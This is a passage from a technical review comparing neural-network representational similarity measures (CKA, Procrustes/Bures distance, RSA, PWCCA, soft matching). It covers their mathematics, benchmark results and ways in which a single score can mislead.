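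A metric also makes it reasonable to represent many networks as points in ordinary Euclidean space. Williams and colleagues positioned brain regions and networks so that the distances between points matched the angular Procrustes distances. About 20 dimensions gave a good match, but two distorted the distances badly. They then applied standard methods to the positions to predict where a brain region lies in the anatomical hierarchy. They also predicted a classifier's test accuracy moderately well, even from its first layer.

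Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, applied the idea to the layers of a single network. They treated the layers as stops on a path from the raw pixels to the correct labels, with the arccosine of CKA as the distance. This let them measure how far each layer had moved along the shortest route to the labels and how sharply the path turned. The triangle inequality alone is not enough for this, because a dissimilarity that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others is a metric but can't measure progress along a path.

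### How much the weaker directions count

CKA and Procrustes distance weight the directions of a representation differently. Suppose two networks with two units each receive the same four inputs. The first network places the inputs at (1.5, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5), (−1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and the second uses the same positions but swaps inputs 3 and 4. Both representations have a strong direction with singular value 3 and a weak direction with singular value 1. The strong direction separates inputs 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 in both networks. The weak direction separates inputs 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 in the first network, but 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 in the second, and these patterns are uncorrelated.

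Only the strong directions match, so XᵀY has a single non-zero singular value, 3 × 3 = 9. Each representation has a squared norm of 9 + 1 = 10. The two scores are therefore

s = 9/10 = 0.900 and CKA = 9² / (9² + 1²) = 81/82 = 0.988.

The unmatched direction holds a tenth of the variance in each network, and it lowers the Procrustes similarity s by a tenth, to 0.9. CKA squares the variances, as its eigenvalue form showed, so the same direction lowers CKA by only 1/82, to 0.988. Because CKA equals s² in one dimension, 0.988 should be compared with 0.9² = 0.81, which is a wider gap than the one between 0.988 and 0.9.

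Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use a similar argument to explain why CKA responds weakly to moderate differences. If two representations have the same directions but different singular values, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the singular values. CKA depends instead on products of squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate. Consistent with this, the paper reports that 97% of the principal components of BERT's last layer could be deleted, smallest first, before the difference measured by CKA exceeded that between two training runs. For Procrustes distance, the figure was about 85%.

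CKA isn't always the more lenient measure. The next table keeps the first network fixed, with singular values 3 and 1, and varies the second.

| Second network | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity s |
|---|---|---|
| Same strong direction, unrelated weak direction | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| Same strong direction, no weak direction | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Same two directions, with singular values 3 and 2 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
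| Same two directions, with singular values 1 and 3 | 0.220 | 0.600 |

CKA is highest for the second network that has lost the weak direction entirely, while Procrustes similarity is highest for the one that has kept both directions and doubled the weaker. In the last row, where the strong and weak directions are swapped, CKA drops much further than s.

### Computing the same distance from kernel matrices

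Although Procrustes distance rotates activations, it needs no information beyond the kernel matrices that CKA uses. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, with X and Y already centred. Harvey and colleagues prove that the nuclear norm of XᵀY equals

F(K, L) = tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½],

where K^½ is the matrix square root of K, which gives K when multiplied by itself. Quantum physicists use this quantity, the fidelity, to measure how hard it is to tell two quantum states apart.

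The two are equal because the singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX = XᵀLX, and XᵀLX has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K^½LK^½. This holds because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the non-zero eigenvalues. Moving X to the front of XᵀLX gives XXᵀL = KL, and writing K as K^½K^½ and moving the first K^½ to the end gives K^½LK^½.

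The squared norm of X is the trace of K, so the Procrustes formula becomes

d² = tr K + tr L − 2F(K, L).

This is the square of the Bures distance between the two kernel matrices. Dividing the fidelity by √(tr K · tr L) gives the normalised Bures similarity, which equals s. Machine-learning researchers had proposed normalised Bures similarity and Procrustes distance separately. Mathematicians already knew that the Bures distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the result also confirms that Procrustes distance is a metric between networks of different widths.

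The contrast with CKA is therefore not between comparing units and comparing inputs, because both measures can do either. They differ in how they combine the singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes distance adds them up, and CKA adds up their squares. The two agree on when networks are identical, since CKA is 1 exactly when s is 1, but they can disagree widely about everything else. Harvey and colleagues show that if both kernel matrices have rank r, then

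CKA / r ≤ s² ≤ r · CKA.

For two layers of rank 10, s² can in principle be anything from a tenth of CKA to ten times CKA, as long as it doesn't exceed 1. In experiments with randomly generated matrices, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three, which suggests that researchers shouldn't expect them to be interchangeable.

### What the distance implies for a later readout

Linear CKA and CCA both measure how well linear readouts of two networks agree on average over random targets. CKA penalises readouts with large weights, while CCA penalises those with large outputs. Harvey and colleagues' 2024 work on decoding shows that penalising both gives GULP, a distance that Enric Boix-Adsera and colleagues proposed in 2022.

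Procrustes distance isn't an average of this kind, but it limits how much the readouts can differ. Scale both representations to norm 1, and choose the penalty so that the readouts' outputs for targets z are XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Let ε be the average squared difference between these outputs. Harvey and colleagues prove that

d⁴ / R ≤ ε ≤ (4d² − d⁴) / R,

where R is roughly the number of directions in which the two kernel matrices differ. (Exactly, it is the squared sum of the absolute eigenvalues of K − L, divided by the sum of their squares.) R is never less than 2, so a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts give similar outputs on average. The reverse holds only when R is small.

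A wide layer could plausibly have a large R. Suppose two networks share one strong direction that holds half the variance in each. The other half is spread evenly over 90 weak directions, which are unrelated between the networks. Then s is 0.5 and d² is 1, half its maximum. But R is 180, ε is about 0.006, or 2% of the average squared size of the outputs, and linear CKA is 0.989.

Whether these two networks are similar depends on how large the next layer's weights can be. A readout limited to small weights relies almost entirely on the shared direction, so CKA is a good measure of similarity in that case. A later layer with large weights could amplify the weak directions, and half the variance would then carry different information in the two networks. This difference affects Procrustes distance but barely changes CKA. The bounds apply only to linear readouts and to averages over random targets,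 and Harvey and colleagues leave the extension to classifiers for future work.

The quantity ε can itself be used to measure dissimilarity. *Centered Kernel Distance* analyses its square root, up to a constant and without the scaling to norm 1. This measure is a metric, and its square has an unbiased estimator, unlike CKA or squared Procrustes distance.

### Why CKA and Procrustes agree about networks A, B and C

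After centring and scaling, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.079 between A and B and 0.070 between A and C. The corresponding angles are 16.1° and 15.2°. Like linear CKA, Procrustes distance therefore puts A slightly closer to C than to B.

With one unit per network, XᵀY is a single number, and its only singular value is its absolute value. Both measures depend only on that value, so s is |r| and linear CKA is r², where r is the Pearson correlation between the two units. A higher r² always means a higher |r|, so Procrustes distance and linear CKA can't disagree about which networks are more similar. For A and B, linear CKA is 0.923, so s is 0.961 and the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.961, which matches 0.079 apart from rounding. The bound that involves the rank gives the same result, because at rank 1 both sides equal CKA.

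Linear CKA and Procrustes distance both depend only on how well a straight line relates the positions in the two networks, and C's positions fit A's slightly better than B's do. The agreement between the two scores is therefore not independent evidence that C is closer to A.

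## Which measure best tracks differences in what networks do?

The formulas alone can't establish whether network B or network C is more like A, but researchers can test the measures against known differences between networks. For each of many pairs, they determine how much the two networks differ in some other respect, such as accuracy or training data, and check whether the similarity scores track that difference. The results depend on which difference they use as the standard.

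### Deleted components and random seeds

Ding and colleagues argue that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. To test the second requirement, they took five pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. For each pair, they compared every layer of the first model with every layer of both. PWCCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gave a greater distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the first model's seventh layer and any of its other layers. CKA could distinguish the second model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were at least four or five apart.

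The first requirement motivated the test described earlier, which deleted principal components from BERT's last layer until the measured change exceeded the difference between two random seeds. A linear classifier, or probe, was also trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining activations. With all the components, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA detected the damage, probe accuracy had fallen to 63%, compared with 70% for Procrustes and 75% for PWCCA. PWCCA detected the damage after only about 55% of the components had been deleted.

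Both tests rest on intuitions about what should matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced them with a numerical procedure. They took the most accurate representation in a set as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy, then correlated the distances with the gaps. The table gives the correlation for each measure as Spearman's rho, which is not used here to compare dissimilarity matrices.

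| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | probe, questions and answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: deleted components and pretraining seed | probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
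| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14: layer and seed | probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet-14: layer and seed | probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because their layers had more units than there were images. On the language tests, Procrustes was never the worst of the three and had the highest average (0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA). These averages are close, so the consistency of Procrustes is stronger evidence for it than its higher average.

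The test with misleading sentence pairs used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) with a different random seed. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from zero to nearly 60%. The distances were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, but they still carried some information about failures on the misleading ones. PWCCA tracked these failures best, followed by Procrustes and then CKA, and the differences were statistically significant at most layers. The sensitivity to random seeds that helped PWCCA here had counted against it in the first test.

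No measure did well when the networks differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, or for the image networks on corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little, or that the two sources of randomness are hard to account for together. They offer these cases as a challenge for future measures.

### Six tests in three domains

*ReSi* tests 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven data sets. Four architectures are graph networks, which classify items such as the papers in a citation network. The language models are BERT, its variant ALBERT and the larger SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters). The image classifiers are three ResNets, two VGG networks and two vision transformers. Three of the data sets are for graphs, two for language and two for images.

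Two of the six tests compare the similarity measures with the networks' predictions. For each combination of architecture and data set, the researchers trained ten networks with different seeds, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates the pairs' similarity scores with their differences in accuracy, and the other correlates the scores with differences in the outputs for individual inputs.

Three tests compare groups of five networks, with each group trained differently. Two networks from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. In one test, the groups were trained on correct labels, partly random labels or entirely random labels. In another, an artificial feature in the training data indicated the correct label always, some of the time or only by chance. In the third, the amount of augmentation (altered copies of the training inputs) varied between groups. The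 sixth test compares the layers of a single network, which should be less similar the further apart they are.

The next table shows one example per domain: GraphSAGE on a network of Flickr images, BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet categories. RSA uses correlation distance and Spearman's rho, CKA is linear, and Procrustes uses representations scaled to norm 1. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 24 measures, calculated from the rounded scores, and tied measures all get the best rank in their tie.

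| Test | Domain | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | graphs | 0.32 (5) | 0.27 (10) | 0.28 (7) |
| | language | −0.23 (18) | −0.06 (10) | −0.14 (16) |
| | images | 0.06 (15) | 0.36 (1) | 0.21 (5) |
| Output difference | graphs | 0.63 (1) | 0.58 (4) | 0.63 (1) |
| | language | 0.44 (9) | 0.48 (7) | 0.40 (10) |
| | images | 0.12 (12) | 0.30 (3) | 0.24 (6) |
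| Random labels | graphs | 0.42 (19) | 0.66 (6) | 0.43 (14) |
| | language | 0.48 (11) | 0.59 (7) | 0.49 (9) |
| | images | 0.75 (16) | 1.00 (1) | 0.72 (17) |
| Shortcut features | graphs | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| | language | 0.47 (7) | 0.38 (13) | 0.43 (9) |
| | images | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Augmentation | graphs | 0.72 (12) | 0.75 (11) | 0.76 (9) |
| | language | 0.61 (2) | 0.61 (2) | 0.52 (5) |
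| | images | 0.98 (1) | 0.90 (5) | 0.71 (10) |
| Layer order | graphs | 0.99 (6) | 0.89 (14) | 0.98 (8) |
| | language | 0.96 (8) | 0.96 (8) | 0.99 (2) |
| | images | 0.97 (1) | 0.87 (5) | 0.55 (6) |

The scores for accuracy, outputs and layer order are rank correlations. The other three tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Its chance level is the proportion of pairs that come from the same group. With two groups of five networks, that is 20 of 45 pairs, or 0.44, but with five groups of five it is 50 of 300, or 0.17. A score of 0.43 is therefore no better than chance with two groups but well above it with five.

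No measure is best overall. In these examples, CKA has the best average rank of the three (6.1, against 7.6 for Procrustes and 8.1 for RSA), but it ranks 14th at ordering the layers of the graph network. Across all tests, architectures and data sets, linear CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Procrustes is consistently in the top half, and RSA doesn't stand out in general. The best measure for images is Jaccard similarity, which takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and computes the share of neighbours common to both sets. Measures based on neighbours also do well on graphs.

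The order changes again if only output differences matter. The results in *ReSi* then favour Jaccard similarity for images, distance correlation for language and RSA for graphs.

If two equally accurate networks make their mistakes on different inputs, their difference in accuracy is zero, so the accuracy test treats a low similarity score as an error. The output test avoids this problem. This may explain some of the results for BERT, where all three measures have negative correlations with accuracy differences but correlations of at least 0.40 with output differences. Chance may also explain some of them. With 45 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and most of the correlations with accuracy differences in the table are below that. Even that threshold is probably too low, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks and so aren't independent.

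Small choices in how researchers apply a measure can matter as much as the choice of measure. *ReSi* includes a second version of Procrustes distance that centres the representations but doesn't rescale them. For BERT with random labels, this version scores 0.86 instead of 0.49, so the overall size of the activations seems to contain information about how much the model memorised. For the outputs of the graph network, the unscaled version does far worse, scoring −0.18 instead of 0.63.

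Except in the layer test, *ReSi* examines only the last hidden layer, which is most directly linked to the outputs. It also tests only one setting of each measure, so it provides no evidence about Gaussian CKA or other forms of RSA.

### Combining several layers

*From Layers to Networks* used *ReSi* to test new measures based on diffusion, which explores a data set by a random walk from point to point. Let C be a network's centred kernel matrix for n inputs, and let P be the matrix obtained by adding 1/n to every entry of αC, where α is positive and small enough that P has no negative entries. Each row of P sums to 1, so the entry in row i and column j can serve as the probability of stepping from input i to input j. Centring P removes the 1/n, and the normalisation in CKA removes α, so the CKA of two such matrices is the ordinary CKA.

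The new measures come from multiplying these matrices. P² contains the probabilities of moving from one input to another in two steps. Since the rows and columns of C sum to zero, the cross terms vanish and the centred form of P² is α²C². Comparing two-step matrices therefore squares the variances in the formula for linear CKA, which gives the largest components even more influence. In the earlier example, where two networks shared a component of variance 10 but not one of variance 1, the score rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. In the benchmark, the final score is one third two-step score and two thirds ordinary score, so the results usually stay close to those of the original measure.

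A second group of measures multiplies the matrices of several layers in the same network. Two inputs get a high value if a chain of similar inputs connects them through the layers. This produces one matrix for the whole network, and CKA or distance correlation then compares the matrices of two networks.

The next table gives correlations with differences in accuracy or outputs. The last column shows the best of the diffusion measures.

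| Network | Difference in | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Best of *ReSi*'s 24 | Best diffusion measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 | accuracy | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BERT | outputs | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM2 | outputs | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18 | accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
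| ResNet34 | accuracy | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ResNet101 | accuracy | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG11 | accuracy | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG19 | accuracy | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/32 | accuracy | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.07 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| ViT-L/32 | accuracy | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Combining layers gave the clearest gain for the outputs of SmolLM2, where using the last four layers raised distance correlation from 0.57 to 0.74. It also helped on the challenge set from Ding and colleagues. The new version of CKA had a rank correlation of 0.41 on antonyms, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes. On numerical reasoning, its rank correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.12 for ordinary CKA.

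But the new measures perform much worse than the best older ones on ResNet34 and both vision transformers. They also combine different layers depending on the architecture and the test, from two layers in some cases to seven in another. The paper describes which selections worked best, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the choice of layers to the benchmark. Testing the measures on new networks, with the layers fixed in advance, would show how much of the improvement remains.

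### Agreement with behaviour

Networks that differ only in their random seed are similar, and a measure might do better at distinguishing networks that differ more. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained versions of four architectures. They trained a linear readout on activations from near the end of each network and used it to classify images. The 17 image sets included ordinary photographs, silhouettes, sketches, noisy pictures and objects with the texture of something else.

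They compared the resulting classifications in nine ways, such as whether two models made mistakes on the same images or confused the same categories. They then asked whether pairs of models with similar behaviour also had similar representations. The average correlations with behaviour were:

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA, with Kendall's tau | 0.52 |
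| Linear predictivity | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression on one network's activations predicts another's. Bo and colleagues found that regressions on trained networks' activations predicted those of untrained networks well, so pairs with very different behaviour scored highly. The regression can collapse a complex arrangement of inputs into a simpler one, whereas Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections.

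They also measured how well each method separates groups of models, using a statistic called d′. It is the mean similarity of pairs within a group minus the mean similarity of pairs across groups, divided by a pooled standard deviation. If pairs within groups average 0.8, pairs across groups average 0.5 and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 3. For separating trained from untrained networks, d′ was 3.70 with Procrustes, 0.87 with linear predictivity and 0.53 with CCA.

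Soft matching was the best at telling architectures apart, with a d′ of 1.6. It pairs individual units, like the methods that Li and colleagues tested, but it also works when the layers have different widths. Let aᵢ be the activations of unit i in the first network across all inputs, and bⱼ those of unit j in the second. The soft-matching distance is

d = √(min Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖²),

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight that links the two units. No weight is negative. The weights of each unit in the first network sum to 1 divided by that network's width, and the same holds for the second network. In a comparison of 256 units with 1,024, each of the 256 can therefore match four units fully or share its weight among more. With equal widths, the best solution is a reordering of the units. Rotating the activations usually changes the distance, so soft matching can detect differences in what single units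 respond to, which Procrustes distance and CKA can't.

The behavioural comparisons separated trained from untrained networks clearly, with a d′ of at least 1.82, but barely separated architectures, with a d′ of at most 0.65. By this standard, soft matching's ability to distinguish architectures is no advantage, because architecture made little difference to how the models classified images.

Some of the pairs behind the correlations of 0.70 and 0.64 consist of a trained and an untrained network, so a measure that captured only that contrast would still correlate with behaviour. The results therefore don't show that Procrustes could predict which of two well-trained networks behaves more like a third. The linear readouts may also favour some measures, because a network's later layers could use information that a linear readout misses. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout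 could change the results.

### Telling model families apart

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) judged four measures, not including CKA, by how well they distinguish model families. They compared 35 trained vision models from six families: supervised convolutional networks, self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised transformers, self-supervised transformers, and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. Supervised models learn from labelled images, and self-supervised models learn without labels.

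Besides d′, they used the silhouette score, which is 1 when models lie much closer to their own family than to another and 0 when they lie on the border between the two. They also used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of models from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families.

| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
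| RSA, with Spearman's rho | 3.79 | 0.51 | 0.912 |
| Soft matching | 3.61 | 0.29 | 0.909 |
| Procrustes | 3.20 | 0.21 | 0.899 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.811 |

RSA came first on all three. Soft matching did best among the measures that fit a mapping from one network to the other, and the more flexible the mapping was, the worse the measure did. Soft matching can only pair units, Procrustes can rotate the whole space, and linear regression can also stretch it. A more flexible mapping can remove more of the differences between two families before they are compared.

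RSA's lead over soft matching is tiny in AUC, and the d′ values behind the average vary a good deal. RSA separates ConvNeXt from self-supervised convolutional networks with a d′ of 9.94. But its average over the five comparisons involving self-supervised transformers is only 1.08, the lowest of the four measures. Soft matching has the highest, at 1.99. The models in this family have quite different training methods, so they may not resemble one another much.

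The measures also differ in which groups of networks they separate well. For ConvNeXt and Swin, d′ is 3.22 with RSA but only 0.85 with soft matching. Soft matching separates supervised from self-supervised convolutional networks slightly better than RSA does (2.85 against 2.37), while linear predictivity hardly separates them (0.23). Wu and colleagues conclude that RSA and soft matching reliably separate supervised from self-supervised versions of the same architecture. That fits the results for convolutional networks, but for the transformers d′ is only 1.00 and 0.92.

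### Why the rankings conflict

Each benchmark uses a different kind of difference as its ground truth, and some of these standards are incompatible. A measure that ignored the random seed would pass the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues perfectly if it gave the same score to all pairs of corresponding layers and lower scores to all other pairs. But it would fail *ReSi*'s accuracy and output tests, where the networks differ only in their seeds and the score has to vary with the seed.

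Bo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also test the measures for different abilities. Procrustes is better than RSA at tracking behaviour, but RSA is better at recognising network families. Both results can be correct if architecture affects how a network arranges its inputs but has little effect on which category a readout assigns to them. Researchers studying behaviour would want a measure that is insensitive to such differences in arrangement, while those studying architecture would want one that is sensitive to them.

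The same property can help PWCCA in one test and hurt it in another. In *ReSi*, PWCCA scores a perfect 1.00 for ordering the layers of both GraphSAGE and BERT, but Ding and colleagues found that it exaggerates the effect of the random seed. They suggest that CCA measures give too much weight to small components. Layers of the same network tend to preserve these components, so neighbouring layers look alike, but a new seed changes the components.

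A benchmark based on outputs can penalise a measure for correctly detecting a change in geometry. Suppose two networks' representations differ only by an invertible linear map that the next layer's weights undo. The outputs are the same, so the benchmark counts a low CKA score as a mistake, even though the geometry has changed. *ReSi* acknowledges a similar problem with its own standards, since two networks that behave identically may still work differently inside.

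Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the studies other than their choice of standard. RSA is computed with Kendall's tau in one study and Spearman's rho in two others. The studies also use different networks, so their d′ values are not comparable.

The size of the differences between networks in a benchmark seems to matter more than the choice among the leading measures. Procrustes separates trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 3.70, and both CKA and Procrustes correlate with the change in probe accuracy across BERT's layers at 0.86 to 0.91. When networks differ only in their seed, the correlations with accuracy are usually below 0.4 and often indistinguishable from zero. The exception among the tests by Ding and colleagues is a set of fine-tuned models whose accuracy on misleading sentences varied by almost 60 percentage points. The correlations for that set are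 0.46 to 0.57.

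## How can a high or a low score mislead?

Benchmarks test how well a measure works across many pairs of networks, but a researcher often has only one pair and one score. A low score may come from a change that doesn't affect the rest of the network, and a high score may come from a few unusual inputs or from how the researcher chose the inputs.

### Moving a group of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some of the inputs move together. They take a centred representation X, make a copy, and shift a subset of the inputs in the copy by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

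q/(1 − q) · (‖m‖² / V) · √D,

where q is the fraction of inputs that stay in place, m is their mean position in X, and V is the average squared length of the rows of X. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the data occupy. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one component, and p if the variance is spread evenly over p components.

The score approaches a limit because, once c is large, the gap between the moved and unmoved inputs accounts for almost all the variance in the copy. Linear CKA then depends on how strongly X already separated those two groups. In network A, input 4 is already far from the others, so moving it further away can never bring the score below 0.838. Moving input 3 instead would bring the score down to 0.003, because input 3 lies close to the average.

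The shift may not affect the rest of the network. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, that layer's outputs stay the same.

Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions. They drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept the same arrangement, and the cubes remained separate. Linear CKA still fell quickly below 0.2, and so did Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.5 or 1.

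We can calculate how the other measures respond to the same shift. The values for Spearman's rho, which is computed from the Euclidean distances, are approximate.

| Distance moved | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity s | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so a shift of 10 is not extreme. It adds about 30% to the total variance, which has little effect on Procrustes similarity. It affects CKA more because the added variance all lies in one direction and CKA squares it. Rho falls because points in different cubes are now always farther apart than points in the same cube. It doesn't approach zero because the order of the distances within each cube is unchanged.

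Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 did not respond to the shift, but this doesn't make it more reliable. Both kernel matrices are almost the identity here, which pushes the score towards 1 regardless of the representations.

Davari and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network for 10,000 images and fitted a linear classifier that labeled about 91% of them correctly. They then moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. Linear CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still labeled more than 90% of the images correctly in both.

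Moving one of the 10,000 images also lowered the score, but the image has to move about 100 times the others' root-mean-square distance from the centre to contribute as much variance as all of them combined. If it moves that far in a direction with little variance, and the participation ratio is 10, linear CKA is about 0.30 and Procrustes similarity is 0.71. Spearman's rho stays above 0.998 because one image is in only 0.02% of the pairs.

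Whether CKA should change when inputs move depends on the research question. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats this kind of test and treats the two representations as identical for classification, since the same classes remain linearly separable. It proposes a measure based on functional maps, which relate functions on one space to functions on the other. After an initial drop, that measure stays at about 0.78 however far the inputs move, which is an advantage if only separability matters. But the distances between classes have changed, and a researcher studying those distances would want the score to reflect that. One image in 10,000 can also determine the CKA score, which is harder to defend.

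### A few inputs that dominate a layer

Dominant inputs can appear in large networks without anyone moving them. Researchers often display the CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network as a heat map. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that the maps of very wide or very deep networks contain large blocks, in which the representations of many consecutive layers are nearly identical by CKA. These high scores don't necessarily mean that the layers treat all images in much the same way, because dominant inputs can produce them.

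In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks to a small share of the images. Inside a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. Most images have small scores on this component, but a few have scores orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the high-scoring images had blue backgrounds. In another network of the same design but with a different random start, they had white backgrounds. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect.

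When one component holds nearly all the variance in two layers, linear CKA approximately equals the squared cosine between their first components. The score then depends mostly on whether the same few images stand out in both layers. Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the largest projections onto the first component, and the blocks of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

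Dominant images can also make scores misleadingly low. The images that dominate vary with the random start, so the block layers of two separately trained networks look very different, even if the networks are about equally accurate. A researcher could therefore find high similarity within each network and low similarity between them, both caused by a small group of dominant images in each network.

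The choice of kernel changes how the blocks look but doesn't remove their cause. The linear kernel produces the strongest blocks because the similarities among dominant images are very large. A kernel based on cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vectors, but it still separates the dominant images from the rest because their activations point in a different direction. With a Gaussian kernel, each dominant image is far from every other image, including the other dominant images, whose activations point the same way but differ in length. With every kernel Nguyen and colleagues tested, removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks.

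Procrustes distance and RSA would also be affected, to different degrees. Suppose two layers share a component that holds 80% of the variance in each, and the rest is spread evenly over 50 directions that are unrelated between the layers. Linear CKA is then 0.999 and Procrustes similarity is 0.80. In RSA, Spearman's rho depends on how many inputs are dominant. If the distances between dominant and ordinary inputs are the largest in both layers, and all other distances are unrelated between the layers, rho is about 0.11 when 2% of the inputs are dominant and 0.44 when 10% are. Ranking limits the influence of a single extreme input, but a large enough group can still produce a substantial correlation.

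The dominance of these images is a real property of the networks, since the images produce unusually large activations. But the networks can perform well without it. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20% of the variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall, and for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. They caution that the penalty may have affected accuracy in other ways. They also studied mainly large networks trained on small image data sets, so the explanation based on dominant images may not apply to language models.

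### Optimising the score directly

All these measures except the rank correlations change smoothly with the activations, so a researcher can train a network to have a particular score. Davari and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy. They trained it further to keep its original outputs while bringing its CKA map closer to a chosen target. Whenever accuracy on validation images fell too far, the procedure put more weight on preserving the original outputs.

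| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, Gaussian CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another test, they gave wide ResNet-34 networks a map almost identical to that of a narrow one, which removed the patterns associated with width. In the network trained to make all its layers similar, they found that part of one class had moved away from the other images. Their theorem describes this kind of shift, but the training objective did not explicitly require it.

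*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a trained network is split in two and the halves are joined by a linear layer that initially changes nothing. Only this layer is then trained, with a penalty on the CKA between the activations before and after it. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. The average CKA between different networks after a similar alignment was higher, at 0.92 for ResNets and 0.88 for a smaller design. A network can therefore score lower against a working version of itself than against a separately trained network.

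These experiments show that CKA can vary widely with little change in accuracy, but not that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. Davari and colleagues say that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, and that they don't mean to discredit earlier work. They are more concerned about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from public collections. They recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance.

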